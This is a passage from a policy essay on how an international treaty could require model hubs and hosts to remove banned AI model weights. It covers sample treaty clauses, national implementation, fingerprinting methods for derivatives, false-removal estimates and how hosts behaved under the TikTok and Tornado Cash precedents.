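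An earlier draft, by Miotti and Wasil in 2023, is much broader. States would prohibit the development, "transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. Read literally, this covers a hub that stores DeepSeek-R1, a user who has it on a hard drive, and the access provider that carried it between them. But the draft leaves national law to settle almost everything that matters to a host, including whether the company must know what it is storing, how quickly it must act and what happens if it doesn't. One article requires emergency plans for stopping the spread of a dangerous model, but the example it gives, withdrawing online access to a model, works only if the developer has kept the weights to itself.

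The two drafts also count computation differently. Miotti and Wasil define a FLOP in 32-bit arithmetic, while Scher and colleagues use the higher of the raw total and its 16-bit equivalent. A model close to the line could therefore be banned under one draft and legal under the other, and a host would have no way to tell which.

### Treaties that make companies liable

Several treaties already oblige states to hold companies responsible for crimes involving computers. Article 12 of the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001, requires this when a senior person commits one of the treaty's offenses for the company's benefit, or when poor supervision by such a person lets someone under the company's authority do so. The UN's cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, has a similar article. So does the Convention on the Rights of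 the Child's 2000 protocol on the sale of children, which requires states to criminalize the distribution of child abuse images. All three let each country choose between criminal, civil and administrative liability.

These articles would do little about a model hub that ignored a notice, because the uploader distributes the file and isn't under the hub's authority in the way an employee is. The treaties are more useful as evidence that states will accept a duty to punish companies if they can choose the form of punishment.

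Article 6 of the Budapest convention also bans distributing programs designed or adapted mainly for breaking into computers, if the distributor intends them to be used for a crime. It exempts authorized security testing. A drafter could reuse that exemption, but the intent requirement would let nearly every host escape liability.

The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) limits the liability of hosts. Article 19.17, which closely follows Section 230, bars the three governments from treating an online service as the author of what its users supply when deciding whether the service is liable for harm. The governments can still enforce criminal law, and services can still comply with specific orders from law enforcement. A hosting duty that relied on criminal penalties or official orders could fit within those exceptions. A new right for injured people to sue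 hubs would be much harder to reconcile with the agreement, and Mexico or Canada could object.

### The British offense

The closest existing ban on a class of weights is in Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Offenders take ordinary image models and train them further on child abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the resulting models. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, the images were already illegal but the models were not.

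Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offense to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" made or adapted to create such images. A "thing" can be a program, information in electronic form or a service, so the offense covers both a file of weights and a website that runs the model for paying customers. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The Act became law on April 29, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DWF. Only parts of it took effect in June, and as of late August ministers had not set a starting date for this offense.

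An ordinary defendant who has such a model can avoid conviction by proving that they didn't know what it was and had no reason to suspect. The conditions are easier for internet services to meet. A company that stores a file for a user commits no offense if it didn't know what the file was when it arrived and removed it promptly on finding out, even if it had grounds for suspicion before then. Access providers and delivery networks are exempt on much the same conditions as under the DSA.

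The exemption protects hosts when they are "storing" information, but the offense also covers supplying it. A hub does both, so the exemption might not cover downloads. A court would probably treat downloads as part of the storage service, since the exemption would otherwise be almost useless to a hub. A treaty clause could avoid the question by mentioning delivery as well as storage.

British companies can't avoid the offense by keeping the files abroad, because it also applies to what they do outside the country. A director or manager who consented to the offense or knowingly ignored it is guilty as well as the company.

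The Act bans models for their purpose and, according to the factsheet, will not punish AI developers whose models other people misuse. That suits a model deliberately trained on abuse images, but it wouldn't work for a general-purpose model that governments had banned for its size or abilities, since such a model has no particular criminal purpose. A law banning that kind of model would have to identify the model itself.

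Even inside one country, the definition varies. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has separate offenses for Northern Ireland and Scotland. The Scottish offense covers only models that produce photographs or images resembling them, while in England a model that draws abusive cartoons can also be illegal. If one Act contains two definitions, dozens of countries writing their own would probably produce many more. A treaty on weights should therefore contain the definition, and national laws should refer to it.

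### A sample clause

The clause below is an illustration. It assumes that the treaty has an annex identifying the banned weights, including derivatives.

> 1. Each Party shall make it unlawful for a company to store banned weights, deliver them to others or run them for customers, once it knows which weights they are.
> 2. A company has this knowledge if an authority has sent it an order identifying the file, if its own staff have identified the file, or if it has deliberately avoided finding out.
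> 3. An order shall state where the file is, which entry in the Annex it matches, why the authority thinks so and how to appeal. The company shall cut off access within 24 hours, or 72 hours if it is a small enterprise.
> 4. Paragraph 1 does not apply to companies that only carry data. A company that keeps temporary copies shall delete them within the time limit in paragraph 3 after it receives the order.
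> 5. A Party may license named institutions to hold banned weights and exchange them for safety research. It shall tell the other Parties which institutions it has licensed.
> 6. The uploader, the developer and the company may each challenge an order before an independent court. An order lapses after seven days unless a court has confirmed it.
> 7. Each Party shall set criminal, civil or administrative penalties severe enough that a company loses more by disobeying an order than by obeying it.
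> 8. An entry in the Annex expires after three years unless the Parties renew it.
> 9. Each Party shall publish its orders and penalties twice a year, and shall answer another Party's question about a particular file within five days.

### Knowledge and orders

Paragraphs 1 and 2 make liability depend on knowledge. Under strict liability, a prosecutor would only have to show that the file was on the server, and a hub would gain nothing by not checking what it hosts. But the First Amendment would make it difficult for the United States to join a strict liability treaty, and the EU would have to give up its rule against general monitoring. A treaty that neither could carry out would not reach the largest hubs.

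The British test for ordinary defendants is a compromise between the two. Under it, a hub would be liable for hosting a banned file unless it could prove that it had no reason to suspect the file was banned. This would catch a company that ignored obvious signs, such as a banned model's name in the title of an upload. It would also make hubs wary of any file with an uncertain origin, and they host many such files. The phrase about deliberate avoidance in paragraph 2 covers the worst cases without making every doubtful file a legal risk.

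Under a knowledge standard, a disguised derivative stays online until somebody recognizes it. The clause sets only a minimum, so a country could go further, for example by requiring large hubs to compare new uploads with the list of banned files.

The treaty also has to specify whose notice counts as giving the hub knowledge that it hosts banned weights. If anyone's notice counted, researchers and rival developers would do much of the searching, and derivatives would be found sooner. But the hub would have to judge every claim, and people would send false ones to get rid of models they disliked. Requiring an order from an authority would spare the hub that judgment, but the authority would have limited staff and might be slow.

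Under the sample clause, the deadline starts only when an authority sends an order. Members of the public could still report files to the authority or to the hub. If the hub's staff investigated a report and confirmed it, the hub would have knowledge under paragraph 2 and would have to act without an order. A hub that left every report unread would risk a finding that it had deliberately avoided the truth.

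The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a British law, offers a precedent from a different field for what an order should contain. Under the Act, an authorized officer who finds illegal weapons content can send a removal notice to a search engine or to a service on which users share material. *Part 2 Offensive weapons* requires the notice to identify the content, explain why the officer considers it unlawful, set a deadline of 48 hours and mention the right to a review. Paragraph 3 requires much the same information, plus the entry in the Annex, so that the hub can see which banned model the authority believes it has found.

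### The companies covered and the exception for research

Paragraph 1 covers running a model for customers because a ban limited to storage and delivery might miss companies that sell access, which would argue that the weights never leave their machines. The British definition deals with this by including a "service". A company that used a banned model only for its own purposes would also be storing it, so it would have to delete its copy once it knew what the file was.

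The clause doesn't cover search engines or pages of links, which is a real gap. The British factsheet describes an anonymous webpage with links to models that could produce the likenesses of 128 named abuse victims. Such pages can do great harm without storing any weights. But a duty covering links would also affect news reports and research papers that mention where a model came from. Countries that wanted to go further could follow the British rule on weapons and let an authority send orders to search engines.

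Researchers need some access to banned models, and so do the authorities, who can't recognize a derivative without a copy of the original to compare it with. The drafter can choose between a general defense for research and a system of licenses. A general defense burdens small laboratories and independent researchers less, but it is easy to abuse, because an uploader could label any file as research and the hub couldn't check.

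Britain chose authorization, and the government took a power to make regulations protecting people whom a minister has authorized to test technology. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), Hanson, a Home Office minister, justified this by arguing that developers can't tell when their safeguards fail unless somebody tests them. Separate defenses cover police work, the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator Ofcom.

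Paragraph 5 follows this approach. A hub could check an uploader against a published list of licensed institutions. But licensing gives governments the power to decide who may study a dangerous model, and a government might refuse its critics. Allowing rejected applicants to appeal would reduce that risk.

### Deadlines, penalties and appeals

Britain sets a 48-hour deadline for removing weapons content and intimate images published without consent. For the images, people who fail to comply can be personally liable under criminal law, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). Forty-eight hours is rather long for a model that has just leaked, because thousands of users could each download even a very large one in that time. The sample clause gives large companies 24 hours and small ones three days, because small companies may have nobody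 at work over a weekend.

Paragraph 7 lets each country choose the type of penalty, as the cybercrime treaties do. A country that cares little about the ban may choose a token fine. A company that cares only about money will compare the cost of removing the file with the fine multiplied by the chance of being fined. If authorities punish one ignored order in twenty, the fine has to be more than twenty times the cost of removal to make such a company comply.

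For a hub that gives files away, the cost of removing a model may be small. If removal cost $2,000 in staff time and goodwill, a fine of just over $40,000 would be enough. A company that earned $1 million from selling access to the same model would need to face a fine of more than $20 million. A fixed sum can't suit both, so national laws should scale the fine to the company's turnover or to what it earned from the model. Criminal liability for managers could also influence a company that can afford any fine, although few prosecutors would use it over a single late removal.

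Under the seven-day limit in paragraph 6, the host takes the file down first and the authority has to justify the order to a judge soon afterward. Some governments will dislike this because their authorities would have to go to court over every order, even when no one objected, and a busy court might let a valid order lapse. The treaty could instead require confirmation only if somebody appealed. That would save a great deal of work with exact copies, but would be less likely to satisfy an American court that regarded weights as speech.

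Expiry matters because a model that is dangerous today may be ordinary in a few years. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Finke surveys existing weapons and environmental treaties and finds none that sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. He recommends that an AI agreement run for a fixed period, after which a new organization would specify the conditions for relaxing it. He worries that under a simple expiry date, developers would spend the wait preparing for the limits to end.

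People would keep their copies of banned weights and upload them again on the day a model's entry on the banned list expired. This would do no harm if governments had let the entry expire because they no longer considered the model dangerous. But if they had merely failed to agree on a renewal, a dangerous model could return to every hub at once. A treaty could guard against this by extending an entry for a few months whenever any party asked for a review.

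### From treaty to national law

In the **United States**, signing and ratifying the treaty would not by itself impose any duty on Hugging Face. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that Texas courts did not have to follow an International Court of Justice judgment in favor of Mexican prisoners whom American police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. The Court reasoned that the treaties behind the judgment did not take effect as domestic law without an act of Congress, and that the president could not order Texas to comply either. The sample clause begins "Each Party shall make it unlawful", which is a promise to legislate, so American courts would almost certainly not enforce it until Congress passed a law.

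Congress has kept such promises before. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, and the changes Congress made to the Clean Air Act after the United States had joined the Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer. Congress passed the chemical weapons law about a year and a half after the United States ratified the convention. During a delay like that, American hubs could lawfully keep distributing every model on the list, and people would know which ones to download while they could. Congress would do better to pass the law before the treaty took effect and have both start on the same day.

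The chemical weapons law also shows the risk of broad drafting. Its wording covered almost any toxic chemical. Federal prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond under it for spreading irritant chemicals on the car, mailbox and front door of a woman who had an affair with Bond's husband. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled for Bond because Congress had not clearly stated that it meant the law to reach an ordinary local crime.

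A hosting law would have a stronger constitutional basis, since sending files across the country is interstate commerce and Congress can regulate it without relying on a treaty. But judges might hesitate to apply a law about catastrophic weapons to a student who ran a small file server. If Congress wanted to include small or free hosts, the statute should cover them explicitly. It would also need to address Section 230, either by creating a crime or by adding an exception for civil fines.

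In the **European Union**, the Council would conclude the treaty with the Parliament's consent, and the treaty would then bind the EU and its member states. A regulation could impose a single ban directly on hosts everywhere in the EU. Once distribution was illegal, the Digital Services Act's procedures for notices and orders would apply. The regulation could also set administrative fines. Criminal penalties would take longer, because the EU can set only minimum rules, and only in certain fields, including computer crime. Each member state then has to put those rules into its own criminal law.

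European judges would also look at how a model came to be on the list. In *Kadi* (2008), the Court of Justice considered a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen because a UN Security Council committee had listed him as a suspected supporter of terrorism. The court annulled the measure as it applied to him, even though the list came from the UN, because nobody had told him the evidence and he had no effective way to contest it. A developer whose model appeared in the Annex could make the same complaint. The right of appeal in paragraph 6 would help only if the court could examine the reasons for the listing as well as whether the file matched the listing.

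**China** would need the least new law for its hosts. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, already requires network operators to manage what their users publish. An operator that discovers prohibited information must stop transmitting it, delete it, prevent it from spreading, keep records and report to the authorities. After the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratified the treaty, a law or regulation could classify banned weights as prohibited information. Alibaba's model hub, ModelScope, would then have to remove them under its existing duties.

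The appeal would be a bigger change for China. Chinese uploaders and developers have little practical chance of overturning a removal order in court, and the government might not want to give them one. The other parties might accept this, because removals in China would be more likely without an appeal, and the harm would fall on Chinese developers. But a developer in Hangzhou would have more rights against a removal order in California than against one in China.

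### Who decides the list and who checks the hosts

A hosting duty would burden countries unevenly. The largest model hub is American, while many of the most popular open models are Chinese. China might suspect the United States of putting Chinese models on the banned list to help American companies, and the United States might suspect China of leaving those models on Chinese servers.

Under the MIRI draft, a technical body proposes changes to the rules, and the United States and China can each veto them. In an emergency, the body's director can change the limits on training for 30 days without their approval. If the same arrangement applied to the Annex, neither country could use it against the other's companies for long, but either could also block the listing of a dangerous model of its own. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book on superintelligence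 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits on training but a council of 15 countries that decides most matters by majority, so no single country could block a listing. Washington and Beijing would probably not accept that for their most valuable models, so a veto with a short emergency power seems more likely.

Compliance would be easier to check than with most arms control. Inspectors under the MIRI draft have to visit data centers to see what the chips are doing, but officials can test a public download from anywhere. An American official could look for a listed model on a Chinese hub, try to download it, record the result and ask the Chinese authority for an explanation.

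A hub can defeat such tests, because it can see roughly where a visitor is and refuse the file to visitors abroad while supplying it at home. Each party would therefore have to test from internet connections inside the other's territory, which could be done by embassy staff, hired testers or an international body with offices in both countries. The treaty should state that these tests are lawful, because a tester who succeeded would have obtained banned weights. Downloading only the first part of the file would usually be enough to prove that it was available.

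An international body could also test how a host responds to orders by uploading a harmless file that it had secretly added to the Annex, then asking the national authority to order its removal. The time until the file disappeared would measure the whole procedure, including the authority's own delays. Published figures alone are less reliable, because a country that reported only five orders in six months might have few banned files on its servers or might not be looking for them.

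Private sharing is much harder to check. If someone puts a model in a cloud account and sends the link to a few colleagues, no outsider will find it by searching. The MIRI draft's protection for whistleblowers would be more useful here than inspections, because an employee of the cloud company or one of the colleagues might report the file. Each country would also have to name an agency to enforce the rules and keep records, and foreign governments could send their questions to that agency.

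The five days in paragraph 9 match the time MIRI allows for answering a question about a suspected violation. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the council can decide that a country has broken the agreement and call for sanctions. But the American and Chinese members must both agree, so neither government is likely to face a formal finding over its own hosts. Each could still publish its test results, or stop enforcing the ban against its own companies until the other acted.

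## Telling hosts which files are banned

The sample clause relies on an annex to identify the banned weights and their derivatives. If a treaty instead forbade hosting any model above a compute cap, hosts would have no way to apply the cap themselves.

### Why hosts need a list

A host can work out a model's size from the file by counting the numbers in it. It can't see how much computation went into choosing them. A common rule of thumb for the computation in a training run is:

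> FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 30 billion parameters, all of which it uses for every token, takes about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP on 2 trillion tokens. That is under the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose. Training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which exceeds the cap. The two weight files would be the same size, and the weights don't record the number of training tokens.

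Some developers publish that number, but many don't. Scher and colleagues charted the training computation of well-known models, but had confident estimates for only some because public data was lacking. Ordinary uploads come with even less information. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face, only 14% of which had disclosed training datasets.

An authority could demand training records and interview staff, which a hub can't, so the authority would have to decide which models broke the cap and publish a list. Errors in the compute estimates would matter most for models near the cap. The estimate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B is five times the cap, so that model would stay on the list even if the true figure were half as large. But a model estimated at 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just over the cap, could easily be legal. The authority should publish its estimates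 so that developers can dispute them using their own records.

A name alone wouldn't be enough for an entry. The authority would need to keep a copy of the banned weights and publish measurements that let a hub recognize them. Hubs can compare an upload with the list in four ways:

| Method | What the hub compares | What it catches | What it misses | Work for the hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and model cards | The upload's title and description | Copies and derivatives whose uploaders say what they are | Files with missing or false descriptions | Almost none |
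| Cryptographic hashes | A short code computed from the file | Unaltered copies under any name | Every altered copy | Almost none |
| Weight similarity | Patterns in the numbers | Most compressed and further-trained copies | Some heavily changed models, and designs the test doesn't cover | Reading the whole file |
| Behavior | Responses to a fixed set of prompts | Many derivatives, including those a company runs without releasing the file | Models that further training has changed a great deal | Running the model |

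### Names and model cards

An uploader describes a model on a page called a model card. Hugging Face also records the parent model it was built from, if the uploader names one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) used this information to build family trees from a dataset of 1.86 million models.

Uploaders usually have a good reason to label a model accurately, because people search for models by name. In late October 2026 the front page of Hugging Face's *Models* listed three altered copies of a DeepSeek model that the company had updated 11 days earlier, all with the original's full name in their titles. One, a compressed version, had 1.38 million downloads, compared with 117,000 for the original. A simple text search would have found this most popular copy. A ban would weaken the incentive, since an accurate title would then get the file removed.

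Names can also point to the wrong model. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on text generated by R1, and it contains none of R1's weights. If R1 were banned, a hub that removed every file with "DeepSeek-R1" in its name would remove this model too, whether or not the ban was meant to cover it.

### Exact copies

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single byte gives a different one. Two different files are so unlikely to have the same modern hash that a hub could automatically remove any file whose hash matches that of a banned file.

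Unaltered copies are common. In *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) compared the hashes of 5,688,779 files on Hugging Face and found that 1,182,818 were exact duplicates. About a third of repositories contained at least one. Removing all the duplicates would save only 8% of the storage space, so many of them were probably small, but some users do upload popular models unchanged. The list should contain hashes of weight files only, since lawful models may share a banned model's configuration files.

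Checking hashes would cost a large hub very little. Hugging Face already compares them to avoid storing the same file twice.

Hashes miss every altered copy, even if the uploader only compressed the model to fit a smaller computer. Wang and colleagues counted 447,457 further-trained language models on the site in early 2025, more than 99% of the language models there. The hashes of a banned original would match none of its further-trained versions. The authority could add the hash of each derivative it found, which would at least stop people from uploading the same derivative again.

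A hub can also separately hash each of a model's tensors, the tables of numbers that make up its weights. This finds more derivatives than hashing whole files, because a derivative may share some tensors with its parent if its maker changed only part of the model. It doesn't help if further training has changed every tensor, even slightly.

### Similarity between weights

Further training usually changes each weight only a little, so a derivative's weights stay close to its parent's. Wang and colleagues measure this by pairing up two models' weights and counting the average number of binary digits that differ per pair. Models from different families typically differ by more than 6 digits. With a threshold of 4, the test was right about whether two models belonged to the same family 93.5% of the time. But Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which are successive generations, differ by about 4. The test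 also works only if both models have the same layout and number format, so it can't be used on many compressed copies.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, avoid lining up individual numbers. They take one large table of weights from each layer of the model and compute its singular values (σ), which measure how strongly the table amplifies signals in different directions. They then reduce each layer to one number, *f*:

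> f = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ

*f* is 1 if all the strength lies in one direction and 64 if it is spread evenly over 64 directions. Averaging across neighboring layers gives eight numbers for the whole model. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their sets of eight numbers.

In a small trial, every related pair scored at least 0.91, including compressed models and models with parts removed, while no unrelated pair scored above 0.23. In a larger trial of 120 pairs, with a threshold of 0.9, the test caught 27 of the 30 related pairs but wrongly flagged 4 of the 90 unrelated ones (4.44%). Ninety pairs are too few to measure that rate well, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 11%. He and colleagues say that larger models and accidental matches in large collections need further study. Both matter for a ban. Most of the models they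 tested had around 7 billion parameters, and a banned model could be a hundred times larger.

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) used more than 110 pairs of models to compare its own method for testing whether models are related with three earlier ones. The earlier methods all gave high scores to models with a shared base, but they couldn't reliably distinguish models of different sizes in one series from unrelated models. This shouldn't matter much for a ban, because a small model trained separately from a large banned one isn't a derivative, and a test that treats the two as unrelated gives the right answer.

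The hub has to read the whole file for any of these tests, which would take about 26 minutes for Kimi K3 at one gigabyte per second. But with the method of He and colleagues, the hub could store the eight numbers and compare them with later additions to the list without reading the file again.

### Tests of behavior

Derivatives also tend to respond like their parents. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give a suspected derivative and its suspected parent the same random snippets of text and count how often they choose the same next token. They then compare the suspected derivative with several unrelated models in the same way. If it agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with any of the unrelated models, they classify it as a derivative.

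On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, the test found 80–90% of the derivatives, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derivatives. It works without the weights, so an inspector could use it on a company that only sells access to a model. Extensive further training makes it less reliable, and unrelated models trained on similar data can look related. Nikolić and colleagues also assumed that nobody was trying to defeat the test.

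Training on the same data can make separate models look more alike than a model and its modified version. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave 250 prompts to 32 models and measured how much their most likely next words overlapped. Models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48 on average, while models trained further from a known parent scored only 0.39 with that parent. A ban enforced by this test alone could remove a lawful model because its developer had used the same public dataset as the banned model's developer.

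The test was better at finding a model's family than its exact parent. Wu and colleagues tried it on five models that DeepSeek had built from Qwen and Llama models. The true parent was among the two closest matches every time but was the closest only once. A hub that relied on the test could remove a derivative of a permitted model because a close relative of the permitted model was banned.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AttnDiff*, run a model with small changes to a prompt and record how its attention shifts between words. Related models, including some that had been merged or pruned, scored above 0.98 for similarity, while unrelated ones scored below 0.22. The tests covered models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

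Running a small model on a few hundred prompts takes little computing power, but a very large one needs a cluster of chips just to load. So a hub would probably run such tests only on files that another method had already flagged.

### Where a ban on derivatives should stop

A treaty should define derivatives by how people made them and treat test scores as evidence. If it defined them by a score, the scope of the ban would change whenever somebody published a better test.

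The ban should cover compressed copies, since they are the same model stored less precisely. They are also fairly easy to recognize. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, models compressed to four bits per number had similarity scores of 0.82 to 0.85 with their originals. The highest score between two different models was 0.81, for a model and a further-trained version of it.

The definition of a banned model should also include **further-trained versions**, or anyone could make a banned model legal with an afternoon's training. It has to include derivatives of derivatives, because *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face went to models that people had altered at least twice. This rule would sometimes ban too much, for example if somebody turned a banned model into a translation tool that had lost the dangerous ability. The authority could exempt such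 a version if its maker showed that the ability was gone and that nobody could easily restore it.

An adapter is a small file of changes to a model. It contains no banned weights and is useless without the original model, so the treaty could allow most adapters. However, an adapter could give a dangerous skill to people who already have the original, so the authority should be able to list such an adapter by name.

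Merged models are harder to judge because they combine the weights of several models, for example by averaging them, and a banned model may contribute only a small share. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, point out that most tests look for a single parent and can miss the others. Their method looks for a candidate parent that is unusually similar to the upload, sets it aside, and repeats until no remaining candidate stands out. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, it found both 96% of the time and named 2.1 models on average, so it rarely named an unrelated one. The models tested had at most 3 billion parameters.

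The simplest rule is to ban any merged model made with banned weights, whatever their share. This would be harsh on hubs under strict liability, because a hub can't measure the share. Under the sample clause, a hub is liable only once it knows what it is hosting, so the authority would have to decide most of the hard cases.

**Small models trained on a banned model's outputs** should stay outside the definition. They contain none of its weights, and the tests can't reliably connect them to it. In a test by He and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 0.98 against another Qwen model, so the test would correctly place it in the Qwen family but wouldn't link it to R1. The web is also full of text written by AI models, so a broad rule might apply to a developer who had never used the banned one. This exclusion leaves a gap, because somebody with a banned model could train a smaller one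 to reproduce some of its abilities and publish that legally. The authority could list the smaller model separately if it was itself dangerous.

### The lists used against child abuse images

Hosts already use shared lists to detect images of child abuse. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain examine such images and give their hashes to companies, which check uploads against them. Many companies use PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool whose hashes still match after somebody resizes or slightly alters a picture.

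The same division of labor could work for model weights. One expert body would examine each model, so even a small hub could check its uploads without employing machine-learning specialists. The list could also be much shorter, with perhaps dozens of models and their known copies instead of millions of images.

Matches would be harder to check for model weights than for abuse images. A trained reviewer can tell within seconds whether the software matched an image correctly, but nobody can recognize a model by looking at its numbers. An altered image also still shows the same abuse, whereas a model derived from a banned one may behave quite differently from the original.

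Image lists can be secret, because hardly anyone has a lawful reason to hold the pictures. A list of banned models would have to be at least partly public, because some institutions would have licenses to hold the weights, and developers would need to know their models were listed in order to appeal. But publishing the names would tell people which models to look for.

In the EU, because of the ban on general monitoring, checking every upload against the list would probably have to be voluntary.

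### How many removals would be wrong

Even a fairly accurate test makes many mistakes when almost everything it examines is lawful. Suppose a government bans one model and a large hub removes every match without review. The example uses these figures:

- The hub has 3,192,960 models, which was Hugging Face's own count in late October 2026.
- It holds 1,000 copies and derivatives of the banned model. This is an assumption.
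- Of those, 200 are exact copies. This is also an assumption.
- A similarity test catches 90% of banned files and wrongly flags 4.44% of lawful ones. These are the rates from the trial of 120 pairs by He and colleagues, and applying them to a whole hub is an assumption.

The test would find 900 of the 1,000 banned files (0.9 × 1,000). It would also flag about 142,000 lawful ones (0.0444 × 3,191,960), so more than 99% of the removals would be wrong.

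| What the hub does | Correct removals | Wrongful removals |
|---|---|---|
| Checks exact hashes only | 200 | Practically none |
| Runs the similarity test on every model | 900 | 142,000 |
| Runs it only on repositories of 300 MiB or more | 900 | 71,000 |
| Removes a file only if two independent tests flag it | 810 | 6,300 |
| Runs one test on the most downloaded 1.5% | 14 | 2,100 |

The size limit comes from *Learning From the Best*, which found that about half of the older repositories on Hugging Face were at least 300 MiB (about 315 megabytes). The example assumes the share is the same today and every banned copy is at least that large. The row with two tests assumes both have the same error rates and make unrelated errors. The assumption of unrelated errors is optimistic, since two tests may well misclassify the same models.

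The approach in the last row finds only 14 files, but those could account for roughly nine-tenths of the downloads of banned copies if these follow the same pattern as other models. The top 1.5% of repositories account for nearly all downloads, and according to 华尔街见闻, 85.6% of models have had fewer than 200 downloads in total. People could switch to other copies, so the hub would have to test more files as they became popular.

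If the hub tests every model, it would need a test that wrongly flags at most about 1 lawful model in 3,500 for even half of its removals to be correct. Showing with 95% confidence that a test's error rate is this low would take more than 10,000 comparisons between unrelated models without a single error.

A longer list would make the problem worse, because each entry gives a lawful model another chance to match by accident. With ten banned models and independent errors, the chance of at least one false match would be 1 − 0.9556¹⁰, or about 37%. The hub would then remove more than a million lawful models. If the banned models were all language models, a real hub could skip its many image and sound models, which would reduce the number of wrongful removals but not eliminate them.

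New uploads are easier to handle than the backlog. Hugging Face grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million models in the first seven months of 2026, adding about 2,500 a day. With one banned model on the list, the test would wrongly flag about 110 new uploads a day. If a reviewer spent an hour on each, reading the model card, running a behavior test and perhaps writing to the uploader, the hub would need about 14 reviewers working eight-hour days. A large company could afford that, and in the meantime it could remove exact copies automatically.

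## How hosts behaved when other laws made them liable

A hub that can recognize a banned file must also be willing to remove it. The best evidence of whether hubs would do so is how companies acted when they faced liability under other laws for an app, a piece of software or their users' posts.

### Apple, Google, Oracle and Akamai under the TikTok law

The 2024 American law on TikTok comes closest to a hosting duty. It applied to app stores and hosting companies, and its penalty of up to $5,000 per US user (Congressional Research Service, 2024) gave the theoretical maximum of $850 billion mentioned earlier. A company would pay only for users it had helped to access the app, but one that had served a tenth of TikTok's 170 million US users would still have faced a penalty of up to $85 billion.

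Oracle stored TikTok's US data and would have lost $480 million to $800 million a year in revenue by leaving, according to an analyst quoted by Fortune (2024). That is $3 to $5 per user, compared with a fine of $5,000 per user. If Oracle cared only about money, a chance of little more than one in a thousand of paying the full fine would have outweighed a year's revenue from TikTok.

The TikTok law took effect on January 19, 2025. Overnight, Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores, and the service itself went offline. The president had signed the law almost nine months earlier, but none of these companies withdrew early, so the episode is better evidence that companies comply on time than that they comply quickly.

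The outgoing Biden administration had said it would leave enforcement to its successor. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), this didn't convince the web-hosting companies that they were safe from prosecution. On Sunday morning, the day before he took office, Donald Trump posted on social media that he would pause the law and protect companies that supported TikTok. Oracle and the delivery network Akamai soon helped restore the service, about 14 hours after it had stopped, according to TechNode's *Apple to restore TikTok on US App Store after Attorney General letter* (2025). ABC News' *TikTok thanks Trump after it begins restoring service to US users* (2025) reported that TikTok publicly thanked Trump for assuring its service providers that they would face no penalties.

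Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores even after Trump's post. They did not restore it when he ordered the attorney general on January 20, 2025 not to enforce the ban for 75 days, or when the Justice Department wrote to both companies on January 30. Apple wrote back on February 8 and Google on February 10. Attorney General Bondi (2025) answered on February 11 that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" over their conduct from January 19 to April 5. Both stores restored the app two days later, after 25 days away.

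Unlike a promise not to enforce, the new letter was meant to bind later administrations too. Companies still faced other risks, and Senator Tom Cotton had warned them about shareholder lawsuits and state attorneys general, according to TechRadar's *Providers hosting TikTok could still face penalties despite extension, experts warn*. Tony Tan, a Google shareholder, sued the company for not complying with the ban and obtained the government's letters through a freedom of information request (Engadget's *Here are the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok*). According to Lawfare, ten companies had received the letters, including Amazon, Microsoft and two content delivery networks, Akamai and Fastly.

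It isn't clear why Oracle and Akamai accepted a weaker promise than Apple and Google did. Oracle stood to lose a large customer in TikTok. The app stores could also wait with less harm to TikTok's users, since people who already had the app could keep using it once the servers were running.

This precedent is partly encouraging for anyone drafting a ban on weights. Large companies obeyed a duty to stop distributing a very popular product before anyone had been fined. But the law depended on the attorney general to enforce it, and the companies stopped complying when the government changed its position. Under a treaty, a government that lost interest in the ban could release its own hosts in the same way, without repealing anything. Giving an independent regulator the power to bring cases would make that harder.

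### GitHub and the Tornado Cash code

GitHub acted faster over Tornado Cash in 2022, under a law that didn't clearly require it to act. Tornado Cash is a program that mixes many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily trace who paid whom. On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury put it on its sanctions list, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder money. The listing barred Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash or its property.

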